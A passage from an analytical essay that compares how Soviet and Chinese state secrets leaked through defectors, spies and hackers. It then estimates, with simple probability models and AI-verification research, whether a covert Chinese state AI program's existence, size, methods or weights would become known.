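| Organisation | Customers, prices, staff names | Customers and installations | Broad outline |
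| Technical detail | Product manuals | Source code | Almost none |

By headcount alone, the Shenzhen project should have leaked the most. If it employed 3,000 people, each with a one in a thousand chance of talking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 95 per cent. The project did leak, but it leaked the kind of thing many participants would know, such as the false names, the sleeping arrangements and the rough state of the machine. Someone who has worked on one component can't hand over the design of the rest. At i-Soon, by contrast, one person apparently collected contracts, manuals and private chats from across the company.

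People can describe a secret building to a reporter without taking anything from it, but they have to copy source code to leak it. The phone restrictions and cameras in Shenzhen made copying harder but did not stop people from talking. Even so, the public learned of the prototype only some eight to twelve months after its completion, six years into the government's drive for self-sufficiency in chips.

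## How the Chinese record compares with the Soviet one

Reuters described the secret chipmaking machine in Shenzhen within about a year of its completion. The Soviet Union kept a much larger project, its illegal biological weapons programme, mostly hidden for some sixteen years. But individual Soviet officials gave foreign intelligence services photographs of papers detailing new radars and missiles that were still in development.

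### What the Soviet Union lost

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, volunteered in 1960 and spied for the CIA and Britain for a little over a year. In *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*, the retired CIA officer Royden (2003) credits him with missile data that proved critical in the Cuban crisis of 1962. The Soviets shot him in 1963, according to the CIA's *Lt. Col. Oleg Penkovsky*. An internal CIA article (1972) noted that analysts were still using the thousands of pages he had photographed ten years earlier, partly because they discussed weapons that appeared only in the late 1960s.

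Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, gave the CIA hundreds of rolls of film and hundreds of pages of notes between 1978 and 1985, mostly about radar and weapons systems for Soviet aircraft. American military officials said in 1979 that his material had saved them "up to five years of R&D time". The KGB arrested him on 9 June 1985, and Moscow announced his execution in September 1986, according to the CIA (2008).

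Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whom the French codenamed Farewell, supplied 4,000 documents about Line X, the KGB's operation for collecting Western technology. Weiss, who had worked on the case in the White House, wrote in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that the documents named more than 200 Line X officers in the West and gave over 100 leads to people those officers had recruited. Vetrov later killed a fellow KGB officer in a Moscow park, and those investigating the killing discovered his spying. Weiss dates his execution to 1983, though later histories give 1985.

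Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a laboratory in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 during a trip to France. He revealed that Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, was developing germ weapons that the Soviet Union had renounced in a 1972 treaty. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the work on anthrax and smallpox in much more detail. He said the programme had employed tens of thousands of people.

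Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist, secretly took notes on the files in his care for about twelve years. He brought suitcases of information to Britain in 1992, according to a review of a biography of him on Mal Warwick on Books. His notes covered KGB agents and operations going back decades, and the public learned of them in 1999.

### How many people defected

Kevin Riehle, a former American counter-intelligence analyst, has done much of the counting of Soviet defectors. His 2020 book *Soviet defectors* identifies 88 intelligence officers who defected up to 1954. The online Soviet Defectors Database now lists 121 for 1924 to 1954, a few still unnamed. The totals may differ partly because the two sources define an intelligence officer differently, but historians were probably also still finding defectors some seventy years later. Nearly half of the 121 left between 1941 and 1946, when the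 war gave them chances that officials lacked in peacetime.

The best evidence on other defectors comes from the KGB. In July 1972 an Armenian KGB officer walked into Turkey with the 1969 edition of a top secret book of people the KGB wanted to find. Riehle estimates in *The “KGB Wanted List” and the Evolving Soviet Pursuit of Defectors* that it had about 2,000 names, including many people who had collaborated with the Germans. An émigré group gave the entries for 470 postwar defectors to Krasnov, a journalist who had defected in 1962. He used public sources to find another 226 people who defected from 1969 to 1984.

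Even the KGB's list was incomplete. The 1979 edition had only 800 entries and left out some well-known defectors who were still alive. A former KGB officer said that Yuri Andropov, then head of the agency, had told his staff to leave the "old geezers" alone and concentrate on a few important traitors.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for China. *Chinese Communist Espionage* (2019), a reference book by Peter Mattis and Matthew Brazil, collects biographies and spy cases, most of them about Beijing's own operations. About a dozen well-known officials and specialists have left China with secrets since 1980, or said they had some. Perhaps half had worked for an intelligence service or the police, though Wang Liqiang's story is doubtful.

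The record contains a dozen Chinese cases in 45 years and 121 Soviet ones in 31. Historians have searched archives for the Soviet names, while the Chinese names come mostly from the press, so the counts do not show that Chinese officers are more loyal. Krasnov's figures are even harder to compare with China's, because Soviet law made it a crime to stay abroad without permission. A sailor who jumped ship therefore counted as a defector, whereas most Chinese people who want to live abroad can apply for a visa.

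The wanted lists also helped settle whether Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964, was a plant. Some CIA officers were so sure Moscow had sent him that they dismissed the 1969 list as part of the same deception. But Riehle found Nosenko in the 1979 edition too, which Moscow had no reason to think the West would see. A similar MSS list could show whether Beijing really wanted to catch the missile specialist who approached the CIA in 1995, but none is public.

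### The two records side by side

| | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Source type | Intelligence officers, a radar engineer, two weapons scientists | Intelligence and police officials, a missile specialist, anonymous insiders, a hacker, people in companies |
| Motive | Anger at the regime, conscience, a wish for recognition; some money | Revenge, conscience, asylum, fear and grievance; money in most cases that Beijing publishes; often unknown |
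| Lag before outsiders knew | 11 years for Line X; about 16 for the biological weapons programme; little or none for some aircraft systems | About a year for the Shenzhen prototype; two years for the camp telegram; almost four for the police minister's speech |
| Technical depth | High: missile data, radar designs, germ weapons | High in Geedge's source code and perhaps in the 1995 missile papers; otherwise mainly orders, names and prices |

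The biggest difference is in technical depth. Tolkachev delivered formulas, diagrams and exact specifications, while most of what the public has seen from China concerns repression, censorship and hacking. This difference may reflect who publishes leaks more than what China has lost, since a foreign air force that obtained a radar diagram would keep it secret.

### The damage done by a few insiders

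The claim that a few well-placed insiders do most of the damage fits the Soviet record well. Vetrov's papers led to the expulsion or exposure of about 200 intelligence officers and their sources, and Weiss thought Line X never recovered. Riehle, in *Soviet and Russian Diplomatic Expulsions*, counted more than 1,500 expulsions of Soviet officials worldwide between 1946 and 1991, but defectors and agents caused only some of them.

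A source could be well placed without being senior. Tolkachev shared an open office with 24 other people, but for most of 1979 his institute's library let him borrow as many secret documents as he liked, provided he returned them the same day. He took them home at lunchtime to photograph them. Mitrokhin looked after files, which let him read about operations that many higher-ranking officers would never have heard of.

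Several Chinese cases follow the same pattern of one well-placed insider doing great damage, including those of Yu Qiangsheng, the missile specialist and, if Beijing's account is right, the cipher technician Huang Yu. But the Xinjiang Police Files came from an outside hacker. The Chinese record is therefore strong evidence that one person can do great damage, but much weaker evidence that this person has to be a well-placed insider.

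### Intelligence officers and scientists

The six famous Soviet cases divide equally between intelligence officers and technical specialists, even though intelligence officers seem more likely to leak. They meet foreigners, know how to arrange a secret contact and have information that another service wants. Penkovsky, Vetrov and Mitrokhin were intelligence officers, Tolkachev was an engineer, and Pasechnik and Alibek were scientists. Vetrov had also trained as an engineer, and his job was to evaluate stolen technology.

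The larger Soviet counts cannot show whether intelligence officers were more likely to leak than scientists, because the database includes only intelligence and state security officers. A fair comparison would need the number of scientists who defected, and also the number of people in each profession who had secrets to give away. If the Soviet Union had ten times as many weapons scientists as intelligence officers, equal numbers of leakers would mean that the officers leaked at ten times the rate.

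Of the five Soviet lessons, this claim has the weakest support from China. China's public defectors seem to support it, since many came from state security or the police and hardly any were scientists, but asylum law favors people who can describe persecution. In the seven spy cases that Beijing has published, at least three of the main defendants had technical or research jobs and none was identified as an intelligence officer. However, the MSS chooses which cases to publish and has good reason to hide traitors in its own ranks. The engineers who described the Shenzhen machine also count against the claim, although they gave away no designs that the public has seen.

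### How late outsiders learned

The KGB reorganised its technology collection in 1970, but the West had no documents about it until 1981. Weiss and a few colleagues had noticed clues during the 1970s, such as a Soviet visitor to Boeing who put glue on his shoes to pick up metal samples. When they asked American intelligence to investigate, officials replied that there was "no evidence" of a grand design.

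The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden even longer. Moscow started expanding it in the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty against such weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists argued about the explanation for years. Pasechnik's account in 1989 was the first from a senior insider.

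American caution also caused delays. Tolkachev first approached the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station in January 1977. Headquarters refused several times to answer him because it feared the KGB had sent him, and he did not have a proper meeting with a CIA officer until New Year's Day 1979. The CIA similarly left most of the Chinese missile specialist's papers untranslated for years because it distrusted him.

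A well-placed spy can also reveal secrets early. Tolkachev provided complete documentation on some weapons before they were operational. An extract on History News Network from David Hoffman's book about him describes research plans extending a decade ahead. The Chinese missile papers apparently included a five-year plan too, so the CIA might have had early warning if it had read them sooner.

In most of the Chinese leaks that can be dated, outsiders learned late, but the delays were usually shorter than the Soviet ones. The loss of the CIA's network became public after about five years. But outsiders found the Xinjiang camps before they saw the orders for running them, and they heard of the Shenzhen prototype after about a year. The Chinese record therefore resembles the Soviet one closely for internal documents, but less so for large physical projects, which have become harder to hide.

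### Traitors in the foreign service

A service that has a spy inside it can lose agents who have made no mistakes. Investigators first suspected Edward Lee Howard, a former CIA officer, of betraying Tolkachev, and later learned that Aldrich Ames had also betrayed him. Earlier, in April 1983, security staff at Tolkachev's institute had investigated a possible leak about a fighter aircraft system he had just reported on. CIA headquarters reasoned that his information could not have leaked, because the agency had not yet sent it to anyone outside. Royden writes that a leak from within the CIA was "unthinkable" at the time.

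In 1987 the KGB sent the CIA a false volunteer, Aleksandr Zhomov, to protect Ames. Zhomov's information helped divert suspicion from Ames.

But penetration of Western services doesn't explain the loss of every Soviet source. Vetrov was caught after he killed a man, and most histories attribute Penkovsky's arrest to KGB surveillance in Moscow.

The Chinese record is moderately similar to the Soviet one, and the evidence is just as mixed. Larry Chin spied inside the CIA for decades, and Jerry Lee conspired with Chinese intelligence shortly before the CIA's network collapsed. Traitors are a serious danger to agents, but a fault in the agency's communication system better explains the scale of the collapse, because faulty software can expose many more agents at once.

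### What strict secrecy achieves

Tolkachev's case provides unusually good figures on how much controls slowed an insider. In October and December 1979 he handed over more than 150 rolls of film he had shot at home, or over 5,000 pictures if each roll held 36. At his two meetings in 1984 he delivered 186 pictures and 61 pages of notes, so the number of pictures had fallen by more than 95 per cent.

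Tolkachev's output fell largely because, from December 1979, staff had to leave their building passes at the library when they borrowed secret documents, so he could no longer take the papers home. The institute dropped the rule two months later because its many female employees complained that they could not go shopping at lunchtime, but it brought the rule back in 1981 and later tightened it. The CIA tried to forge his pass but had trouble matching the colour. Soon after it succeeded, the institute introduced a new design. Fear also reduced his output. After the investigation of 1983 he burned most of his spying equipment, and the CIA then refused to give him another full-sized camera.

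China's experience also suggests that secrecy limits what leaks. Reporters learned that the Shenzhen machine existed but not how it worked. The evidence from Xinjiang is less clear, because the hacker may have copied the police files before the authorities tightened their controls in 2019.

The evidence that strict secrecy slows leaks is therefore fairly strong in both countries, but it is much harder to support the claim that secrecy never stops them. Hoffman writes that in the early Cold War the CIA had no real foothold on the streets of Moscow because recruiting there was too dangerous. Some secrets from those years may never have reached the agency.

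### Differences that could break the comparison

Study abroad should make it easier to recruit Chinese citizens than it was to recruit Soviet ones. Penkovsky could hold long meetings with his handlers only when he travelled to the West with Soviet delegations, and Tolkachev had to meet his in the streets of Moscow. China's education ministry counted about 700,000 people who went abroad to study in 2019 alone. Some later take sensitive jobs, and foreign services can get to know them years before that, as Beijing says happened in Italy and Britain. This access matters most for recruiting young people, because officials who already have secret work face strict travel controls.

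China's market economy also creates more places from which secrets can leak. The contractor i-Soon had to advertise for customers, while a Soviet weapons institute belonged to the state and did not. Money is also more useful to a Chinese spy, because it was far safer to spend in Beijing in the 2000s than in Tolkachev's Moscow. Tolkachev accepted a salary equal to the American president's, but said he would just store the cash and wanted it mainly as proof that the CIA valued him.

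One person can take more material when the files are digital. Mitrokhin took about twelve years to make his notes, and Tolkachev could smuggle out fewer papers in summer because he wore lighter clothes. Whoever took Geedge's files copied more than 600 gigabytes. An intruder can also copy digital files from another country without meeting an insider, which was impossible when Soviet archives were kept in a locked building.

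Computers also help the state. Tolkachev walked near the American embassy for hours looking for diplomatic cars, and returned to some "tens of times" without making contact. Facial recognition cameras could flag that behaviour in a Chinese city today. CIA officers in Moscow relied on the KGB being unable to follow every foreigner all the time. One put on a Russian hat, ate garlic and splashed himself with vodka to pass as a local worker. Such a disguise would not hide his phone's location, or his face from a camera network. The 1979 wanted list included 80 people still living inside the Soviet Union, some of whom had evaded the KGB for more than 30 years. Evading the state for that long would be much harder in China now.

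Family ties have affected leaks from both countries. Tolkachev refused an escape plan partly because his wife and son did not want to leave Moscow for good. The KGB placed informers near defectors' relatives and sometimes used a relative to lure a defector home. China can put the same pressure on many more people, because millions of Chinese citizens and emigrants abroad have relatives at home. But a large diaspora also gives leakers more people they can trust to pass on documents and contact journalists, as exiled Uyghurs did with the China Cables.

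The West's political appeal is probably weaker in China than it was in the late Soviet Union. Tolkachev was angry about what the regime had done to his wife's parents, and he had read the dissident writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. He wrote that no sum of money would make him approach the Chinese embassy, but that he "would prefer to live in America". His Soviet salary was well above average, so hardship did not drive him. A Chinese engineer today has seen his country grow rich and may regard the United States mainly as a rival. He could still resent corruption, a purge or the detention of relatives. A volunteer's history can also involve more than ideology, as Vetrov's did. Weiss attributes Vetrov's offer to his beliefs, but Oleson (2024) adds that a Frenchman with links to counter-intelligence had once helped him hide an incident from Soviet officials in Paris.

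Ideology also affected how many Soviet defectors' stories reached the public. Riehle (2024), in *Everybody Needs Help Sometimes*, describes how activists, journalists, academics and intelligence officers helped them publish articles and books, sometimes with Western government support. Few former Chinese officers have found a comparable market. The Soviet record is therefore longer, but some of its best-known stories reflect the politics of the people who helped write them.

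These differences probably make mass leaks of files more likely in China and long careers for agents inside Chinese cities less likely. It would be unsafe to use a Soviet figure, such as the eleven years before Line X was exposed, as a forecast for a Chinese project.

### The secrets and spies that never enter the record

Suppose a government runs twenty secret programmes. Six become public after an average of four years, while the other fourteen are still secret and some may stay so for decades. A researcher who can see only the six might wrongly conclude that secrets leak in about four years.

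The same problem affects the shorter Chinese delays. A programme that China started in 2020 can appear in a list made in 2026 only if it leaked within six years. One that will take fifteen years to leak is missing, just as Line X would have been missing from a list made in 1980. The Chinese delays may therefore look shorter than the Soviet ones partly because the slower leaks have not happened yet.

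Undisclosed agents cause an error in the other direction. The public knows about Tolkachev because the KGB caught him and Moscow announced it. If he had retired quietly, the CIA would have had little reason to reveal his name, and historians might have concluded that Soviet radar secrets were safe. The KGB could not have put him on its wanted list either, because it would not have known about him. China may have lost weapons secrets in the same way, and neither Beijing nor Washington would want to say so.

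Nobody knows the size of either of these errors, so they cannot be assumed to cancel out. The Soviet list is also more complete for reasons unrelated to how well the Soviet Union kept its secrets. The state collapsed, an archive in Ukraine released the KGB's 1979 list, and the CIA declassified much of its own material. *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces*, by Bird and Bird, accompanies a release of more than 1,000 documents. The Chinese Communist Party still controls its archives, and the CIA still wants to recruit the party's officials.

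## Would a secret Chinese state AI program leak?

Companies do most of China's best-known work in artificial intelligence, and they publish much of it. A secret state program would have to draw on the same researchers and scarce chips. Outsiders would probably find it much easier to learn that such a program existed than to obtain what it had built.

### Who builds China's AI

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a 2026 article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, considers four possible leaders: Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. All four have released model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with enough computers can download and run them. State-backed laboratories, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, have also published models.

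The government steers these organisations more than it commands them. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes "East Data, West Compute", a plan that officials conceived in 2020 and that has become a main channel for building computing infrastructure. Strider sells intelligence about China to companies, so it has some interest in stressing Beijing's role, but the plan is public. The state can also block what it dislikes. Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported in September 2026 that Beijing had ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up. That same month, according to Internetua, a Ukrainian technology site citing Gizmodo, China's internet regulator was examining DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing users' queries to Claude, an American model.

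The Chinese state could gain much more control over AI without starting a secret project. In one ChinaTalk scenario, Beijing allows the release of a powerful new model but begins testing every later model for hacking ability before release. In another, it arranges controlled sharing of the strongest domestic models.

There is no good public evidence of a single secret state AI program. *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, a blog post, points to a military complex of about 1,500 acres in the south-west of the capital, where there are signs of underground construction. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The post argues that the site has room for a huge data centre and a ready excuse for heavy security, but both points would also fit a command bunker. Its argument is about what the site could hide, and evidence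 of chip deliveries or new power lines would be much stronger. The lack of evidence doesn't rule out a program, since a well-hidden one would leave none.

### Passports and permission to travel

In early March 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers against travelling to the United States. The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* then reported that, according to insiders, DeepSeek employees who worked on its models had to hand in their passports and could no longer travel abroad freely. It was unclear how many of the firm's roughly 130 employees this covered, or whether the company or the government had ordered it. The Decoder also reported that officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, had started screening investors before they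 could meet the management.

By May 2026 the controls had spread to other firms. Fortune's *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (2026), which relies on a Bloomberg report, says that people doing strategically important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. They included founders and executives as well as researchers. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* notes that Bloomberg's unnamed sources did not say how widely the rule applied. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says that researchers at these other firms were also handing over their passports to their employers. The other accounts mention only approval, so it is less certain that firms other than DeepSeek held passports.

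Exit-ban rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 cover possible breaches of industrial and technological security as well as criminal investigations. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also needed Beijing's approval to leave the country, even for short trips. Government departments had told several people about the requirement and planned to extend it to more people over time.

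Beijing has long treated nuclear scientists and managers of state companies in this way, but the rules now also cover private firms. They make it harder for a researcher to meet a foreign intelligence officer or defect during a conference, and a researcher whose children are in Hangzhou has a strong reason to come home. The rules may also lead ambitious engineers to leave China early in their careers, as Bloomberg noted. An engineer who leaves at 25 takes fewer secrets with him, but a former classmate in China may later confide in him.

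News of the controls leaked quickly. People familiar with the family rule described it to reporters while officials were still informing the people it affected. This is some evidence that people in this industry talk, although complaining about a cancelled holiday is much less dangerous than describing a secret laboratory.

### Whether the program exists

The Xinjiang camps and the Shenzhen chip machine are the best precedents. Researchers found the camps partly by satellite, and people who knew about the Shenzhen project told Reuters. A large AI program could be discovered in either way. Its data centre would need a lot of electricity and cooling, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how analysts already follow the largest sites from space. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes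 that infrared cameras can detect heat from chips inside a concealed building, and suggests that contractors and local residents might report suspicious activity.

But a data centre's purpose is harder to identify from the outside than a camp's. Watchtowers suggest that a supposed college is really a camp, but a secret AI project could use the same racks and cooling towers as an online shop. The Soviet organisation Biopreparat concealed its germ weapons work for years by claiming a civilian purpose. Beijing could do the same by putting its program inside a commercial data centre, where only the people running the computers would know what they were used for.

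A program that was still at the research stage could be almost invisible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had found about half of those advances with less computing power than a single server of eight Nvidia H100 chips can provide. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wanted to build the most advanced AI would eventually need a big cluster, which suppliers and power companies would also know something about.

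A secret program's researchers might be easier to notice than its buildings. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide matter to the most advanced AI work. Many of the Chinese researchers among them have studied or worked abroad, and their names appear on papers. If forty of them stopped publishing and answering messages, their former colleagues would wonder why. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb. A similar silence in China would be a useful clue, but it would be more ambiguous now than in 2024, because travel rules, commercial rivalry and stricter licensing could also make a Chinese laboratory go quiet.

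### How big it is

Outsiders could roughly estimate the program's size without a leak if they had already found its buildings. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres from satellite images and public records, calculates their capacity partly from their cooling equipment. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes the group's warning that the true cooling capacity can be up to twice or as little as half the estimate. Epoch AI also said it could miss many sites below 100 megawatts, which together might hold a lot of chips. It was describing the United States, where permits and local news reports are easier to find than in China.

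Even with an accurate figure for a shared site, somebody would need internal records to tell how much of it the secret program used. The contractor leaks are a better guide here than the defectors, because i-Soon's files listed customers and prices that no single police bureau knew. An AI program would need suppliers of chips, generators and cooling systems, whose sales departments would keep similar records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, lists finance, procurement and legal staff among those who could reveal an undeclared data centre, along with the workers who build and guard it.

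A partial leak could mislead. The Xinjiang Police Files gave excellent figures for one county but left the regional total uncertain by hundreds of thousands of people. Similarly, one supplier's invoices might show 20,000 chips going to an unnamed customer without showing whether four other suppliers had similar orders.

### How it works

The public learned that the Shenzhen machine existed without learning its design, which suggests that an AI program's methods would be less likely to leak than its existence. This assumes nobody could borrow secret papers as freely as Tolkachev, the Soviet radar engineer, did.

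A valuable idea about training an AI model might take only a page to explain, whereas a lithography machine has many thousands of parts and nobody can remember its full design. Because so many promising ideas fail at scale, hearing which one had worked could save a rival a great deal of money on experiments. A researcher could pass that on over dinner without copying a file, and monitoring his desk would not prevent it. The travel rules are therefore a sensible precaution from Beijing's point of view.

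The few people who know the most important methods would also be the most closely watched. They would be well paid and probably proud of their work, unlike i-Soon's hackers, who complained about their salaries. An outsider who received one of these methods could not easily tell where it had come from, because another laboratory might have discovered it independently. Foreign developers could therefore use a leaked method for years without the public learning that it had leaked from China.

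Chinese developers often publish their AI models, and a secret program that started from these models would have fewer secrets to leak. Foreigners would already know most of its methods, so only what the program had added since would be secret.

### The model weights

Model weights are stored as files, and a model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up about a terabyte. Whoever took the files of the censorship company Geedge copied more than half that much data. The best precedents for stealing weights are therefore the Geedge leak and the Xinjiang Police Files, where an intruder needed no help from a disillusioned official.

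TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found that neither American AI laboratories nor existing data centres were secure enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights. This is not direct evidence about Chinese security. But Chinese companies have had no obvious reason to protect weights that they planned to give away, and a state program that hired their engineers might inherit some of their security habits.

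Preventing the weights from leaking is still easier than preventing people from talking. Operators can limit how much data leaves a data centre. At one gigabyte a day, copying a terabyte would take nearly three years, by which time the developers would have replaced the model. The program could also keep its computers off the internet, though the legal ban on connecting unprotected classified systems did not stop the police files in Xinjiang from leaking.

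Leaked weights would be easier to authenticate than a leaked speech, because anyone with the right hardware could run the model and see what it could do. A forger could pass off a published model as a secret one, but researchers could check for this by comparing the weights of the two models. Proving who had trained the model would be harder.

The public might never hear of a theft by a foreign intelligence service, while an activist or a criminal would be more likely to publish the weights or offer them for sale.

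### Fewer people, more closely watched

Large AI projects still involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists leave out many others who would know something, such as construction workers. But some strong developers are much smaller, and DeepSeek had a staff of about 130 in early 2025.

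Automation may further reduce the number of people a program needs. American companies are trying to have AI systems do their engineers' work, and Scher expects a substantial shift within several years. A program that needed fifty people instead of five hundred would have far fewer potential leakers. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could require automated engineers to be trained to report violations and refuse to take part in them. A government running a secret program would leave that training out, but the people who left it out would know why.

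AI also makes it easier to watch the people who remain. Many offices already use software that records what employees open and blocks large transfers. Scher proposes letting international inspectors oversee such software, but a state could use the same tools to find a leaker. An AI model can read every message that 2,000 people write, which a human security officer cannot do, and it can flag an engineer who opens files unrelated to his task. It would not notice a conversation in a park, however, and it would produce false alarms. An officer who had to investigate dozens of them a day might miss a real leak.

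### What a simple calculation can show

Suppose, as in the i-Soon illustration, that each of N insiders has the same independent chance p of leaking in a given year. The chance that all of them stay silent for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt), so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

With 2,000 insiders over five years, Nt is 10,000. The answer then depends almost entirely on p.

| Yearly chance that one person leaks (p) | Chance of at least one leak in five years |
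|---|---|
| 0.000004 | 4% |
| 0.00004 | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 63% |
| 0.000245 | 91% |

The smallest and largest values of p come from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes 2016). Grimes wanted to test whether thousands of scientists could have faked the moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. He estimated p from three American scandals that insiders had exposed: the NSA's internet surveillance programme PRISM, the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. His lowest estimate, 0.00000409, came from PRISM, and his highest, about sixty times as large, came from the FBI case.

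The PRISM figure is low partly because Grimes counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 as insiders. He did this to favour the conspirators, and acknowledged that far fewer people would have known. If only 3,000 had known, p would be ten times higher, and the chance of a leak from the imaginary AI program would rise from 4 to about 33 per cent.

His formula also differs slightly from the one above because it caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know the secret. For 2,000 people over five years, the two formulas agree at the lowest p, but at p = 0.0001 his gives about 60 per cent instead of 63.

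Readers soon found a more serious fault. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, showed that Grimes had used the wrong equation for secrets whose number of keepers changes over time. The error did not affect the case that matters here, in which the number is fixed. Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody could derive a general value of p from three examples when one was more than fifty times the others. The editor who had handled the paper replied that three estimates were better than none, which is true, but they are a poor basis for a forecast about China.

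Grimes estimated p from three secrets that had all come out, so the real p could be lower. He acknowledged that this might bias his figures but thought his other cautious assumptions outweighed it. All three whistleblowers were also Americans who could go to American newspapers, whereas a Chinese engineer would need a foreign outlet and risk a death sentence. On the other hand, a foreign intelligence service might offer him a fortune, and the FBI's hair analysts had no such offer.

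The assumption that insiders act independently is just as doubtful, because they share a boss, a workplace and a political system. A purge or a frightening accident could turn many of them against the program at once, while a loyal and well-run team might have nobody who would talk. If leaks cluster in this way, no leak at all is more likely than the formula suggests for the same average p. Suppose the program is equally likely to be tight (p = 0.000004) or loose (p = 0.0001). The chance of a leak in five years is then about 34 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if the average of the two values is put into the formula.

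The calculation also leaves out intruders, a limitation Grimes acknowledged in his own model. If a hacker had a 5 per cent chance each year of getting in and exposing the program, the chance of exposure within five years would rise from 4 to about 26 per cent, even with the lowest p. Better computer security would then do more than loyal staff to keep the program secret.

Finally, N differs for each secret. The next table uses p = 0.0001 and illustrative values of N, except for methods, where N is the size of DeepSeek's whole staff in early 2025.

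| Secret | People who could leak it | Chance that one does within five years |
|---|---|---|
| The program exists | 2,000 | 63% |
| Its size | 500 | 22% |
| Its methods | 130 | 6% |
| Its weights | 20 | 1% |

These figures cover only leaks by insiders, and their order is more reliable than the percentages themselves. Satellites would raise the chance of outsiders learning the program's size, and an intruder would raise the chance of the weights being stolen, perhaps by a lot. The main methods might also be known to fewer than 130 people.

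### The case for counting on insiders

Several recent papers on how governments could check compliance with an agreement to limit AI rely heavily on people revealing what they know. Baker and colleagues describe six ways of checking, three of which depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. They argue that hundreds of people would find it hard to keep a large violation secret. Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find covert projects and suggests rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

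Some potential leakers might also act out of fear of the technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, suggests that people working on a secret project may worry about superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). A Soviet radar engineer did not have this motive. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers in its cases seemed to have acted partly on moral grounds, and at least 90 per cent were employees of the organisation they exposed. But case studies of people who spoke up can't show how many colleagues felt the same and kept quiet.

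The proposals would be hard to carry out in China. The draft treaty's commentary acknowledges that paying whistleblowers could look like paying citizens to defect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs with asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance as highly feasible within a year. A government could announce such a program in that time, but building the channel would be harder, as the CIA's experience in China showed. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees should regularly visit an office that foreign inspectors control, so that nobody could tell which of them had reported something. That might work well at a declared laboratory, but Beijing would not send the staff of a secret laboratory to such an office.

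Scher proposes extending asylum to a whistleblower's family. Beijing's latest travel rules weaken this offer, because a spouse or child who needs permission to leave China can't freely join the whistleblower abroad.

### Scenario writers and the expectation of tight secrecy

*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, describes a contest between a leading American AI developer and a fictional Chinese one, "DeepCent". When China falls behind, its leaders send all new chips to a single site, which holds millions of processors, about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. China later steals the weights of an American model. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that it uses a fictional company to avoid singling out DeepSeek, Tencent or Alibaba, all of which it describes as strong contenders.

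A site of that size would be very hard to hide, so the scenario is a poor guide to whether a program could stay secret. Beijing might prefer several smaller centres for this reason, although spreading out the work would involve more people and suppliers. If China can steal an American model, as it does in the scenario, Beijing also has to worry that the Americans can steal its own.

Other evidence suggests that Beijing would have a better chance of keeping a program secret. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups that evade AI rules, but low in effectiveness against states. One country's whistleblower program cannot easily reach insiders in another country's AI project, and a small team in a single secure building could in principle do the training. Even Baker and colleagues accept that a state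 might keep a project secret by using only a few carefully vetted people and watching them closely.

This is the strongest reason to doubt that insiders would leak methods or weights, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that they would reveal the program's existence. The people who described the Shenzhen project did so despite its strict controls and without needing an official whistleblower program. A small research team would also depend on builders, electricians and chip suppliers whom the security service could not vet as thoroughly. One example in the RAND paper is an underwater data centre, which would be harder to see from space but might require help from one of the few companies that know how to build one.

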